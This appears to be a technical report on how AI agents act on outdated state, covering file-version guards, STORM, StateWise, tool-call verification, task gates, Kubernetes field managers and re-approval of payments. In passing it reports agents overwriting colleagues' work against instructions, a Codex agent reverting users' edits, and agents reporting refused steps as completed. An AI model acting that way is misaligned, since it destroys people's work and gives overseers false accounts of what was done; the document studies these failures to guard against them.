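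Larger models also fail to check again. When Claude Sonnet 5 was not notified of a change, it gave the outdated answer or another wrong one in half of the ConcordBench tasks. But stronger agents can check without being prompted. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in the published SWE-Shift cases where a person had changed the code.

Even large models vary greatly in how often they recall an old value instead of the latest one. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, size explained only about 6 percent of the differences in how well models recalled the latest value. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 out of 188 across all list lengths, while o1, an older reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 22. Frequent recall of old values is therefore not inevitable. Removing old text can still help some models, as clearing the conversation history did for the five systems tested in SWE-Shift.

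Almost all the evidence that models leave conclusions unrevised comes from small and mid-sized models, and Fan and colleagues say they did not test the strongest ones. The longest conversations they tested ran to about 15,000 tokens, far less than an agent can accumulate in a day's work.

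## Which checks can be built into an agent's tools, and what do they miss?

An agent changes its environment only through its tools, so a tool can block an action based on outdated assumptions even when the model fails to detect the problem. But the tool can check only the data it can access. A file tool can check whether a file has changed since the agent read it, but not whether the agent still has a good reason to edit it.

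### Refusing to write to a changed file

A *modified-since-read guard* does for a file on disk roughly what the If-Match line does for a web resource:

1. The agent reads a file with its file tool. The tool returns the text and records the file's version, which may be a counter, the time of the last change, or a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents.
2. The model works out an edit and asks the tool to write it.
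3. The tool compares the file's current version with the recorded one.
4. If they match, the tool writes the file and records the new version.
5. If they differ, the tool leaves the file alone and returns an error telling the agent to read the file again.

The tool makes the comparison on every write, so the model doesn't have to start the check. Another program can still save the file between steps 3 and 4 unless the tool blocks it. The tool usually can't do that with ordinary files, but the gap lasts only milliseconds.

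When people edit the same files as an agent, the type of version its tool checks matters. If the tool keeps its own counter and raises it only for its own writes, a colleague's save from a text editor won't change the counter. A modification time or a hash comes from the file, so it normally reflects that save.

As with If-Match, an agent that fetches the new version and then writes its old text still erases the colleague's change. If the tool keeps one version number for the whole file, the agent may even pass the check by rereading ten lines that don't include the change.

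### The same file through another tool

Coding agents usually also have a *shell*, which runs typed commands and can change files without the file tool. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the file tool and the shell in three command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They first replaced the model with a script that issued the tool calls, so the results show what the tools allow, regardless of how a model would behave. The script read a file and later wrote to it, and something else edited the file in between.

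| Agent | Write with the agent's own file tool | Write through the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Refused | Erased the edit |
| Codex CLI | Erased the edit | Erased the edit |
| Gemini CLI | Erased the edit | Erased the edit |

Even in Claude Code, the guard protects only writes made through the file tool, not those made by shell commands. A shell command that replaces one word in the current version of the file keeps a colleague's changes to other lines, but one that overwrites the file with the agent's old copy erases them.

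Li and colleagues then had a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, operate all three agents. It kept the other edit in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file before writing or by adding text to the end. Another 12 runs gave no result because the write didn't complete. The model's behavior made up for the missing guard, at least in these tests.

That is reassuring for this model, but it isn't a guarantee. An agent that adds text to the end of a file preserves a colleague's edit whether or not the agent noticed it. Even if the 99 runs were independent, they would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4 percent. Other models may also reread less often.

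### When the target file is unchanged

A guard on one file misses changes to the other files an edit depends on. STORM, the system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, checks all of them with a rule called *local state consistency*. Let S be the agent's read set, with each file g listed alongside v_obs(g), its version when the agent last read it. Let v_cur(g) be the file's current version. A write is valid only if

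v_obs(g) = v_cur(g) for every file g in S.

Suppose an agent has to add delivery charges to a shop's invoices. It reads shipping.py, where a function returns the charge in euros, and invoice.py, which it will edit.

| Time | Event | Version of shipping.py | Version of invoice.py |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads both files | 4 | 9 |
| 10:02 | A colleague makes the function return cents | 5 | 9 |
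| 10:03 | The agent asks to write invoice.py, adding the charge as euros | 5 | 9 |

A modified-since-read guard checks only invoice.py, which is still at version 9, so it allows the write. A delivery charge of €5 then appears on invoices as €500. STORM also checks shipping.py, which has moved from version 4 to 5, so it refuses the write. The refusal contains the current text of invoice.py and a notice that shipping.py has changed. The agent can then reread shipping.py, convert the charge from cents to euros and try again. If invoice.py itself had changed, the refusal would also show which lines were different.

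After a refusal, STORM briefly reserves the target file for the refused agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's writes. The reservation covers only the target file, invoice.py, so another change to shipping.py could cause a second refusal.

The mechanism is a form of optimistic concurrency control, and it needs a complete read set. If the agent had learned about the delivery function from a shell search or an email, shipping.py might not be on the list. The list also includes files that are irrelevant to the edit. If an agent has read 50 files and each has a 1 percent chance of changing before the next write, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. STORM would block the write each time, even if the only change was to an unrelated help page.

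The developers tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries whose code has been removed. Agents must rewrite the code so that it passes the libraries' tests. A manager agent divided the work among up to four other agents. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Arrangement | Share of all tests passed | Average share passed per library |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.7% | 66.4% |
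| Shared files, with instructions to avoid conflicts | 24.0% | 65.4% |
| Separate copies, merged at the end | 24.6% | 63.8% |
| Shared files, with STORM | 46.2% | 82.5% |

The agents that had only instructions often violated them and silently overwrote each other's work. STORM also passed the largest share of all tests with two other models, but its average per library was lower than a single agent's (70.5 against 75.3 percent with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 63.2 against 65.2 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro).

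The version check may not account for all of the improvement. STORM's agents also added comments giving each edit's author and purpose, and the manager planned around dependencies. In one detailed case, on the jinja library, the manager gave two interdependent files to the same agent, and the records contain no rejected work on that part. The experiments also involved only agents whose edits went through STORM. It would not refuse edits that a colleague made in an ordinary editor.

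### Checking the facts behind an action

Agents often keep notes from one task to the next, and these notes can go out of date even when no file in the current read set changes. Suppose an agent notes that a branch (a line of development) in a software project is unprotected, meaning that people may overwrite its history, and the project's owners later protect it. When the agent next updates the branch, it may rely on the note and overwrite the history.

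Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, built a system that looks for such notes before an action takes effect:

1. The agent proposes an action that would change something, here overwriting the branch.
2. StateWise removes or alters one stored record at a time and has the model plan again with everything else unchanged.
3. If the proposed action changes, StateWise checks whether the record is still correct. It looks up facts that a program can observe, such as the branch's protection, and asks the developer about matters of intent.
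4. It corrects any outdated record, keeping the old value and the evidence for the correction.
5. The model plans again, and a separate check compares the new action with the corrected records and fixed safety rules. If StateWise can't settle a record that the action depends on, it stops.

In the example, the agent would now open a request for others to review its change. Formally, let P(T, S) be the action the model plans for task T using records S, and let S_r be the same records with only r removed or altered. Record r is *decision-critical* if

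P(T, S_r) ≠ P(T, S).

This limits the check to facts that affect the action, whereas STORM compares every file the agent has read. But testing one record at a time can miss duplicates. If two notes both say the branch is unprotected, removing either one may leave the plan unchanged. StateWise partly addresses this by also checking some records that are clearly linked to the action but gave an inconclusive result.

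The main test had 150 coding tasks, of which 125 required the agent to act and 25 required it to stop. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Deleting a doubtful record made the agent safer but barely more useful, because the agent then lacked information it needed. StateWise did better than the agent did on its own with a correct record, so repairing the record can't explain all of the gain. The extra planning and the answers from developers may have helped too.

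StateWise depends heavily on finding and storing corrections. Its score fell by 78.7 points without the part that checks records, and by 76.7 points without the part that corrects them. In both cases it completed none of the tasks that required an action and succeeded only on tasks where the right choice was to stop.

On a separate set of 150 cases, Peng and colleagues compared StateWise with an instruction to inspect the current workspace and refresh relevant information. The agent followed the instruction in 105 cases but reached a correct and safe outcome in only 63 of the 150 (42.0 percent), compared with 88.7 percent for StateWise. At least 42 of the cases with a refresh therefore still went wrong. The agent chose what to inspect, so it may have looked at the wrong things. It may also have found the new value and kept its old plan.

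StateWise requires developers to specify in advance which parts of an action can depend on which kinds of record, and how to verify each kind. In the tests, the agent was given one faulty record at a time, and simulated developers answered its questions. StateWise can also miss a change that happens after it has verified a record, because its final check uses the corrected records and doesn't necessarily look at the environment again.

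### Did the failed action really fail?

An agent can also be wrong about what its own last action did. Suppose it asks a server to send a customer a welcome message. The server sends it, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent receives a timeout error. If the agent assumes the message wasn't sent and tries again, the customer gets two messages.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a *verify-before-retry* wrapper around the agent's tools. The wrapper tests a *postcondition*, a fact that should hold if the action has worked. For adding an invoice to a table, the postcondition in state s is

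C(s) = (the row exists) and (its invoice number is right) and (its amount is right).

When a tool returns an unclear error, the wrapper around it waits and then checks the postcondition, which is the state the action should have produced. If the postcondition holds, the wrapper reports success without repeating the action. If it fails, the wrapper sends the request again. If the result is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again. Every attempt carries the same *idempotency key*, a label that lets a server recognise and ignore a repeated request, if the server supports such keys. Checking only that a row exists would not detect that the server had half completed the entry.

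The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72 to 20 percent in the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent in the invoice task. Without the wrapper, 96 percent of those invoice runs still ended in the right state, so a test that checked only the final state would have missed most of the duplicates.

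Each result comes from 25 runs, and two of the six reductions across tasks and fault rates are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the unprotected agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, which an ordinary agent might not do.

In a separate run of the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80 percent of the time and produced duplicates about 20 percent of the time, compared with 72 and 28 percent for the full wrapper. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. A retry can introduce errors, for instance if the server has completed the action but its effect isn't visible yet.

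Shared environments create a further problem that the simulator didn't test. The agent may add an invoice but never receive the confirmation, and a colleague may then delete the invoice because it is wrong. The postcondition is now false, just as it would be if the first attempt had failed, so the wrapper would send the request again and could restore the wrong invoice. The wrapper would need a history of changes, as well as the current state, to distinguish a deletion from a failed attempt.

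### Telling the model or stopping it

Developers can also put such checks in the model's instructions, which is easier, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Warning a browser agent about page updates didn't help, though the same agent later succeeded with page validation. Most of Peng and colleagues' cases remained unsolved even with an instruction to refresh information.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared several levels of control on the same simulated purchasing projects. Over 44 messages, a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps again without wanting them repeated. The agent succeeds only if it carries out every permitted request exactly once, repeats a step only when told to, and does nothing else.

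In one condition, the agent had only the conversation. In the others, it also received an accurate checklist, a direct instruction for each message (such as "already done"), or that instruction plus a gate that rejected forbidden steps. The table shows the percentage of 128 ten-step projects that succeeded.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
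| Conversation only | 25 | 38 | 80 |
| Accurate checklist | 32 | 55 | 80 |
| Instruction for each message | 68 | 84 | 88 |
| Instruction and gate | 98 | 98 | 95 |

When the models ran without reasoning, they often repeated steps that the checklist showed as done. Telling them what to do about the current request helped much more than showing them the facts. Reasoning narrowed the differences, and the remaining gap between the instruction and the gate could be due to chance.

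The gate's high scores are weak evidence about the model behind it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a program that attempted every request would succeed in about 99 percent of projects behind the same gate. The scoring also counted a step as performed if the agent quoted the step's code while refusing to perform it. When the researchers stopped counting those cases, the gate's lead over the instruction was no longer statistically significant for Qwen3-235B.

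A gate also has to report its refusals to the agent promptly. In one set of runs with the smaller model, the agent reported 70 of 86 refused steps as completed, because it learned of the refusals only in the next turn. When the gate notified the agent in the same turn, the agent made this error in none of 89 cases.

### When the gate has the wrong facts

A gate allows or blocks steps according to its own record, so an error in that record can block correct work. The gate in this study used a plan that a language model had extracted from the user's instructions. Across the Qwen3-235B tests with the gate, the agent failed to carry out a permitted step 68 times. In 35 of those cases, the gate's record wrongly marked the step as blocked, and the agent had no way to override it.

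Zhang and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the record. The success rate fell from 98 percent to 72 percent with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, to 41 percent with 1.9, and to 6 percent with 6.5. One step wrongly marked as done was enough to make a project fail.

The gate must also identify which step a request refers to. When another model reworded the users' requests, this identification was still right about 97.7 percent of the time, or roughly one mistake per 44-message project. Success fell from 100 to 78 percent with the gate and from 92 to 58 percent with instructions alone. Agents with only the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before, because they didn't depend on the identification.

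Results on two existing benchmarks show that a gate can help when it has clear rules to enforce. On airline customer service tasks, where clear rules determine which bookings an agent may change, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 percent. It made no difference for the smaller model, which rarely attempted forbidden changes. On PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when an intended action is due. The gate there enforced a judgement the agent's own model made in a separate call, and the smaller model's score fell from 63 to 55 percent. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct.

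A program can reliably tell whether a file has changed, so a strict refusal is reasonable when it has. Deciding whether a colleague's message cancels a task requires interpretation, and a gate that gets it wrong can do more harm than an instruction the model is free to question. Zhang and colleagues suggest switching from the gate to instructions for projects whose extracted plan fails an automatic consistency check. Their check flagged every project in which the gate had blocked correct work.

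Their simulated projects had one user and no colleagues doing any of the work, so it was safe for this gate to mark a step as done only after the agent completed it. In a shared project, a colleague might order the goods by phone. Unless someone updated the record, the gate would block the steps that depend on the order and still let the agent order the goods again.

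## What should an agent do when it finds that a person has changed something?

A tool that rejects an agent's write protects a colleague's change only until the agent tries again. Suppose an agent has to add a new customer to a newsletter's mailing list.

1. At 10:00 the agent reads version 7 of the list and prepares a new copy with the customer's address added.
2. At 10:02 a colleague deletes the address of Mr Ortiz, who wants no more newsletters. The list is now at version 8.
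3. At 10:03 the agent tries to save its copy. The tool refuses, because version 7 is out of date.
4. The agent follows the error message and reads the list again, so the tool now records version 8 as read.
5. The agent sends the copy it prepared at 10:00. The versions match, the tool saves the copy, and Mr Ortiz is back on the list.

The version check tests only whether the agent has read the current version, not whether the text it sends takes that version into account.

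Starting from version 8 and adding only the new address would have worked here, but it doesn't work in every task. If the agent had to make the list match the sales department's customer sheet, it would find Mr Ortiz on the sheet but not on the list, and add him again. No version check can detect this mistake, because the agent would be applying an old intention to current data. Before retrying, the agent has to compare what it first read with what is there now and ask why the address disappeared.

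### Continue, merge, re-plan or ask

Once the agent knows what has changed, it can *continue* with the planned action, *merge* its change with the person's so that both survive, *re-plan* from the current state, or *stop and ask*. The choice depends on whether the person's change makes a precondition of the planned action false, whether it shows that the person now wants something different, whether the person had the authority to make it, and whether anyone could undo the agent's action.

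| What the colleague does | What it means for the agent | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an unrelated file | Every precondition still holds | Continue |
| Corrects another address on the list | Both changes can stand | Merge |
| Moves the newsletter to a new mailing service | The agent would be editing a list that nobody uses | Re-plan |
| Deletes an address that the task would restore | The colleague may want the opposite of what the task requires | Stop and ask |

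Authority matters most in the last case. If the colleague runs the newsletter, the agent should leave the address off even if nobody answers its question. If the colleague deleted the address by accident, whoever set the task may want it back, but the agent can seldom tell from the list alone whether the deletion was an accident.

When the agent is unsure, it should prefer the reversible choice. It can leave Mr Ortiz off the list and report that it did so, because anybody can add him later. But it has to ask before sending a newsletter, since nobody can recall it afterwards.

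Asking about everything doesn't work either, because people stop reading the questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Automatic approval was among the causes in 80 of them. Some users had switched off approval prompts because a single session could produce hundreds.

### A changed world or a mistaken belief

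Before re-planning, the agent has to decide which of its other conclusions still hold. That depends on whether the world has changed or the agent was wrong from the start. Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished the two cases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). An *update* brings beliefs up to date after the world has changed, while a *revision* takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same.

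The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine. The same logic can determine whether an agent wipes a disk. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of two disks, A and B, holds customer data, and then learns that A holds some.

An agent believes that only one of two disks, A and B, holds data, and then learns that A does. If this is better information about the same moment, the agent should revise its beliefs. It still believes that only one disk holds data, so it concludes that B is empty and can be wiped. If an engineer has put customer data on A in the meantime, the agent should update its beliefs instead. It can no longer assume that only one disk holds data, because the original data may be on B, and wiping B could destroy it.

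Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to every belief, which makes the difference explicit. Let p mean "A holds customer data" and q mean "B holds customer data". At time t₁ the agent believes

⟨¬(p ↔ q), t₁⟩,

which means that exactly one of the two is true at t₁. A revision adds ⟨p, t₁⟩, and ⟨¬q, t₁⟩ follows. An update adds ⟨p, t₂⟩, which implies nothing about q at t₁. An agent that stores its notes without times can't make this distinction, and a bare list of the files on A doesn't help it. It needs the files' dates, a change log or the engineer.

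One observation often requires an agent both to record a change and to correct an earlier belief. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, describes a warehouse agent that believes it is snowing on Route 1 and expects its trucks to be late. One truck arrives on time. The arrival is a change in the world, but the most likely explanation may be that it never snowed, in which case the agent should expect the other trucks on time too. Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of updating doesn't naturally support that conclusion, because under it an observed change never corrects a belief about the past. *A knowledge based framework for belief change* (1994) also found that this account rests on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

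Boutilier's remedy is to compare explanations. Each consists of a starting situation w, an event e and an outcome v, and each part has a score for how surprising it is, where 0 means fully expected. The scores add up:

S(w, e, v) = S(w) + S(e given w) + S(v given w and e).

The agent then believes whatever follows from the explanation with the lowest total. As an example with invented scores, suppose an agent has deleted several database tables that seemed unused, and an engineer restores one of them.

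| Explanation | Starting situation | Event | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody used the table, and the engineer found a use for it minutes later | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The table was in use all along, and the engineer repaired the damage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table was therefore probably in use when the agent deleted it, which means the activity log missed something. Every other deletion that relied on the same log is now doubtful, so the agent should check those tables before doing anything else. If the engineer says the need arose only this morning, the surprise of the event drops from 3 to 0 and the other explanation becomes the more likely one. The agent should then leave the restored table alone, but it has no new reason to doubt its other deletions.

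### Ten server copies become three again

Some software is designed to restore a recorded state. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, relies on *controllers*, which repeatedly compare the actual state with a desired one and correct any difference. If a website should run as three copies and one crashes, a controller starts another without human intervention.

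Problems start when a person changes the desired state in one place and a program keeps an older version in another. Suppose a team uses a file to set how many copies of an application should run, and a deployment controller regularly applies that file to Kubernetes.

| Time | Event | Number in the file | Number set in Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The website runs normally | 3 | 3 |
| 2:10 | Traffic surges, and an engineer sets the number to 10 directly in Kubernetes | 3 | 10 |
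| 2:12 | Seven more copies start, and the website recovers | 3 | 10 |
| 2:15 | The deployment controller applies the file again | 3 | 3 |
| 2:16 | Kubernetes shuts down seven copies, and the website fails again | 3 | 3 |

LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) reproduces this with smaller numbers. After the number of copies was changed directly from three to five, applying the unchanged file with kubectl, the standard command-line tool, set it back to three without a warning or error.

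The controller can already read the current number, 10, but its rule is to correct every departure from the file, so reading the number more often would not have helped. The rule does not distinguish an engineer's emergency decision from an accident. A language-model agent makes the same mistake if it tries to correct every departure from its own plan.

### Turning the overwrite into a conflict

Kubernetes can also record who set each field. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes a mode in which the server stores a *manager* for every field, meaning the program or workflow that last set it. With this mode, the emergency goes differently:

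1. The deployment controller applies its file and becomes the manager of the number of copies.
2. The engineer sets the number to 10 with an ordinary edit. Ordinary edits never fail because of a conflict, so the change succeeds and the engineer's tool becomes the manager.
3. The controller applies its file again, with the number at 3. Another manager now holds the field with a different value, so Kubernetes rejects the request and ten copies keep running.
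4. The error names the field and its manager. In LearnKube's test, part of it read: conflict with "kubectl": .spec.replicas.

The controller can respond in three ways. It can force the change, which would set the number to 3, take the field back, and bring the website down again. It can avoid that outage by leaving the number out of its request, which gives up its claim to the field, or by copying the 10 into its own configuration and sharing the field with the engineer.

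Yet Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on objects they own and manage, because the controllers might not be able to resolve the conflicts. A controller that follows this advice returns the website to three copies, just as before. The advice makes sense for a simple program that would otherwise get stuck, but less so for an agent that can look up when the field changed and ask the engineer about it.

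An agent can force some fields without forcing the rest. In a Kubernetes (2022) post, a developer complains that kubectl can only force every field or none, whereas the underlying interface lets a tool choose field by field. An agent could use that interface to restore a mistyped label and leave the ten copies alone.

Giving up a field too early can also do damage. Suppose the team wants an automatic scaler to choose the number of copies. If they remove the number from their file before the scaler has set it, nobody manages the field and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy. The documentation therefore suggests leaving the number in the file until a conflict shows that the scaler has taken over.

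By default, kubectl uses the manager name "kubectl" for every server-side apply, whoever runs it. If an engineer and an agent both apply changes under that name, Kubernetes treats them as the same manager, and the agent can overwrite the engineer's value without a conflict. The agent therefore needs its own name. It also has to use apply requests, because an ordinary update goes through regardless of who manages the field. Even then, a manager's name doesn't show why someone made a change or whether they were authorized to make it.

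### Merges that succeed and are still wrong

A *three-way merge* compares two edited versions with the *base*, the version both started from. If only one side changed a part, the merge keeps that change. If both sides changed it differently, the merge reports a conflict. A three-way merge would have preserved the colleague's edit to the mailing list. Mr Ortiz's address is in the base and the agent's copy but not in the current list, so only the colleague changed that part, and the merge leaves the address out. Only the agent added the new customer, so the merge includes the customer.

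Whether comparing three versions preserves a person's change depends on the rule for combining them. In the website example, the base and the file's value are both 3 and the live value is 10, so an ordinary three-way merge would keep the 10. LearnKube explains that kubectl's usual mode also compares three versions (the last one applied, the live one and the new file), but it treats every value in the file as what the user wants now, even if the user hasn't touched that value for a year. In the website example, it would therefore change the live value back to 3.

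A merge also depends on knowing which parts are separate. Kubernetes merges lists of containers, the packaged programs that run together, by matching the containers' names, but it replaces certain other lists whole. In custom types of object without a description of their structure, it replaces every list whole, and LearnKube warns that people can lose data this way.

A correct merge combines the text of two changes but doesn't check whether they work together. Suppose a payment program tries to charge a card up to three times and allows ten seconds for each attempt, and the checkout page gives up after 120 seconds. If an agent raises the number of attempts while an engineer allows more time for each one, the merged program could keep trying after the page has given up.

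| Version | Attempts | Seconds per attempt | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| Agent's version | 10 | 10 | 100 seconds |
| Engineer's version | 3 | 30 | 90 seconds |
| Merged version | 10 | 30 | 300 seconds |

Each change stays within the limit by itself. The changes are to different settings, so the merge reports no conflict, but together they may make the program keep trying to charge a customer who has already seen an error. Editors that let several people type at once would produce the same contradiction, even though they merge individual insertions and deletions rather than whole files.

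The agent chose ten attempts because ten attempts of ten seconds each fit within 120 seconds. The engineer has since changed the other setting to 30 seconds, so the agent has to recalculate, and it can now make at most four attempts. In general, an agent should treat a merged file as a new version that nobody has examined, and check whether its reasons for the edit still hold. Running the tests helps if they cover the combination of changes, but in SWE-Shift all the original tests passed after an agent had deleted a colleague's code.

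### Undoing the agent's work and the person's with it

An agent may also discover that its own earlier action was a mistake. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent or its user return to an earlier state. The system takes snapshots of the files and running programs in the agent's *sandbox*, an isolated working area. It can't take a snapshot of an outside database, so it saves the old contents of the affected rows before each change and their identifiers afterwards. To undo the agent's work, it goes backwards through the changes, restoring the old rows and deleting any that the agent added.

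A colleague's edit can get caught in this:

1. At 10:00 the agent changes a customer's delivery address. Planarian saves the old row, which includes a credit limit of €500.
2. At 10:02 a colleague raises the credit limit to €2,000 in the company's usual software.
3. At 10:04 the user sees that the new address is wrong and rolls back the agent's work.
4. Restoring the saved row brings back the old address, and the old credit limit with it.

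If the agent had added the customer and the colleague had then filled in the details, the rollback would delete the whole row. Guo and colleagues guarantee a consistent result only if nobody else affects the data that the agent can read or change, which rules out most shared databases. Their database test replayed an agent's recorded requests from 50 tasks. The system added about 3 percent to the running time, but the test did not show how it handles other people's edits.

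An undo is a write, so it needs its own check. Before restoring the old address, the system could check that the row still contains the address the agent wrote, and it could leave the other columns alone. Planarian would have to save the new values as well, since it keeps only the identifiers of the changed rows. If the check failed, the agent would again have to choose between merging, re-planning and asking.

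Rolling back a whole file system to undo an agent's changes may also discard the user's unrelated changes, as Zhong and colleagues point out, and a snapshot of one directory mixes the changes of everyone who writes there. Their system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes in a separate store until the user commits them. If the user rejects them, the real files stay as they are, including any edits the user made in the meantime.

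In 11 tests, a routine command such as a build secretly damaged files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight tests, and in the other three the user could still have rejected the damaging changes. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and no person edited the same files during the tests.

The risk of losing a user's edit returns when the agent's changes are committed. YoloFS copies an existing file when the agent first writes to it, and the commit later replaces the original with the agent's copy. If the user has edited the original since the copy was made, the commit erases that edit. The review before the commit compares the agent's files with the current originals, so the user's edit should show up as a removal, but the user has to notice it.

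The agent also needs to know about the rollback. Its transcript still lists the undone actions as completed, so Planarian adds a note describing the restored state. When a person undoes the agent's work by hand, usually nobody adds one. The agent may then rely on a file that no longer exists, or find it missing and recreate it.

### What coding agents are told to do

*gpt 5 codex prompt* is a copy of the published instructions for GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from 2025. Under these instructions, the agent must never revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks it to. It should read such changes carefully and work with them if they are in files it has recently worked on, and ignore them if they are in unrelated files. If it notices unexpected changes during its work, it should "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed."

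A later revision adds that the agent should not amend a commit unless asked to. Amending replaces the latest set of changes saved in the project's history, and a colleague may have made those changes.

These rules cover continuing, merging and asking, but they overlap. If a colleague edits an unrelated file while the agent is working, the agent should ignore the edit under one rule and stop under another. The instructions also attribute every change the agent didn't make to the user, although another agent or an automatic formatter could have made it. They don't mention checking whether the reason for the agent's own edit still holds.

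Written rules are also weak protection. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user reports that Codex restores files to the previous commit as "clean up" if someone changes or moves them while it is working. The user describes this as repeatable, but it is one person's account. Among the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 56 involved a model that didn't follow explicit instructions. In 28 reports, the instructions had dropped out of the model's context when the surrounding program shortened a long conversation. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't measure how often agents fail to follow instructions, but the reports show that a rule can be lost in the middle of a task. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Codex CLI's own file tool did nothing to stop an overwrite.

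One reply to the forum post recommends giving the agent its own branch and combining its work with everyone else's through a review. People can then keep editing their files without the agent changing them. The two sets of changes must still be merged, and the reviewer has to look for contradictions that the merge doesn't report.

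## When must a person's approval be given again?

A person who approves an agent's action checks the proposed action, the object it affects and the state of things at that moment, and agrees to that combination. If somebody changes any of these before the agent acts, the approval may be stale, and the person may have to give it again.

### A €400 payment to a different account

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and a manager has to approve each payment.

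1. At 10:00 the agent proposes to pay Meyer Heating €400 for invoice 118. The supplier's record lists a bank account ending in 111.
2. At 10:01 the manager checks the invoice and the account, and approves the payment.
3. At 10:02 a colleague edits the supplier's record, and the account now ends in 222.
4. At 10:03 the agent submits the payment. The payment program looks up the supplier's account and sends €400 to the one ending in 222.

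This is a silent substitution. "Pay Meyer Heating €400" still describes the payment, so nothing alerts the manager to the change. The supplier may have changed banks, or the colleague may have believed a forged letter, but the manager has no chance to ask which.

Saving the account number with the approval would keep the money from going to the new account. But if the supplier really has changed banks, the payment would go to an old account that may be closed. The program needs to compare the approved account with the current one and stop if they differ.

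The same thing can happen when a person approves a tool by name. *Matoi* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support operation that issues a refund, retrieves a document and sends a notification. A configuration update can add a data export to the operation without changing its name. In 2025, a flaw in one coding tool let someone alter a configuration that the user had already approved, and the tool did not ask for approval again.

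### What an approval should record

A program can compare the two accounts only if the approval is a detailed record and not just a yes. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe such a record, which they call a receipt, at a company that uses coding agents to develop a design product. A receipt r is valid in the current state G only if

trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G).

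In words, someone with the right authority gave the approval for this target and its current version, H(G). The action is within the agreed scope, nobody has used the approval yet, and it has not expired or lapsed for another specified reason.

A payment depends on several records, so its approval needs a version for each. The payment program would compare the following:

| Item | Approved at 10:01 | Found at 10:03 | Result |
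|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Bank transfer | Bank transfer | Match |
| Payee's account | Ends in 111 | Ends in 222 | Different |
| Amount | €400 | €400 | Match |
| Supplier's record | Version 6 | Version 7 | Different |
| Invoice 118 | Version 3 | Version 3 | Match |
| Expiry | 11:00 | 10:03 | Still open |
| Already used | No | No | Match |

The program would stop and send the manager a new request showing both account numbers. The comparison and the payment have to be one atomic operation, or a colleague could still edit the account between them. Pang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their system.

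The evidence comes from one company. Five proposed code changes reached the stage where an approval applied to one exact version. Three went on to a test release, and two stopped before they were merged. In one episode, a new commit arrived after the approval, and the system rejected the old approval and test results.

An approval to pay an invoice can lapse even if every detail of the payment stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a manager approves paying a supplier's invoice, and the company then blocks that supplier. The paper's system, EffectMatch, rejects the approval because it was tied to the state of the whole task. EffectMatch also marks an approval as used just before the agent makes its first change. If the program then crashes and restarts, it can't use the same approval to pay the invoice twice, but the manager may have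 to approve the payment again even though it never went out.

EffectMatch also compares the result with what the person approved. If marking an invoice as paid makes the database create a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch undoes both changes. On 12 business tasks with approved results written in advance, it allowed every correct run and rejected the wrong results in all 39 combinations of task and fault. The researchers introduced those faults themselves, so the test doesn't show how often people would have to approve again in ordinary work.

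A person may also take an hour to answer a request. The system described in *Faramesh* (2026) therefore records the approval and evaluates the action again under the current policy and state, rather than letting the approval authorise the action directly.

A later decision can replace part of an earlier one. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) defines the agent's remaining work as

P = A_latest \ done,

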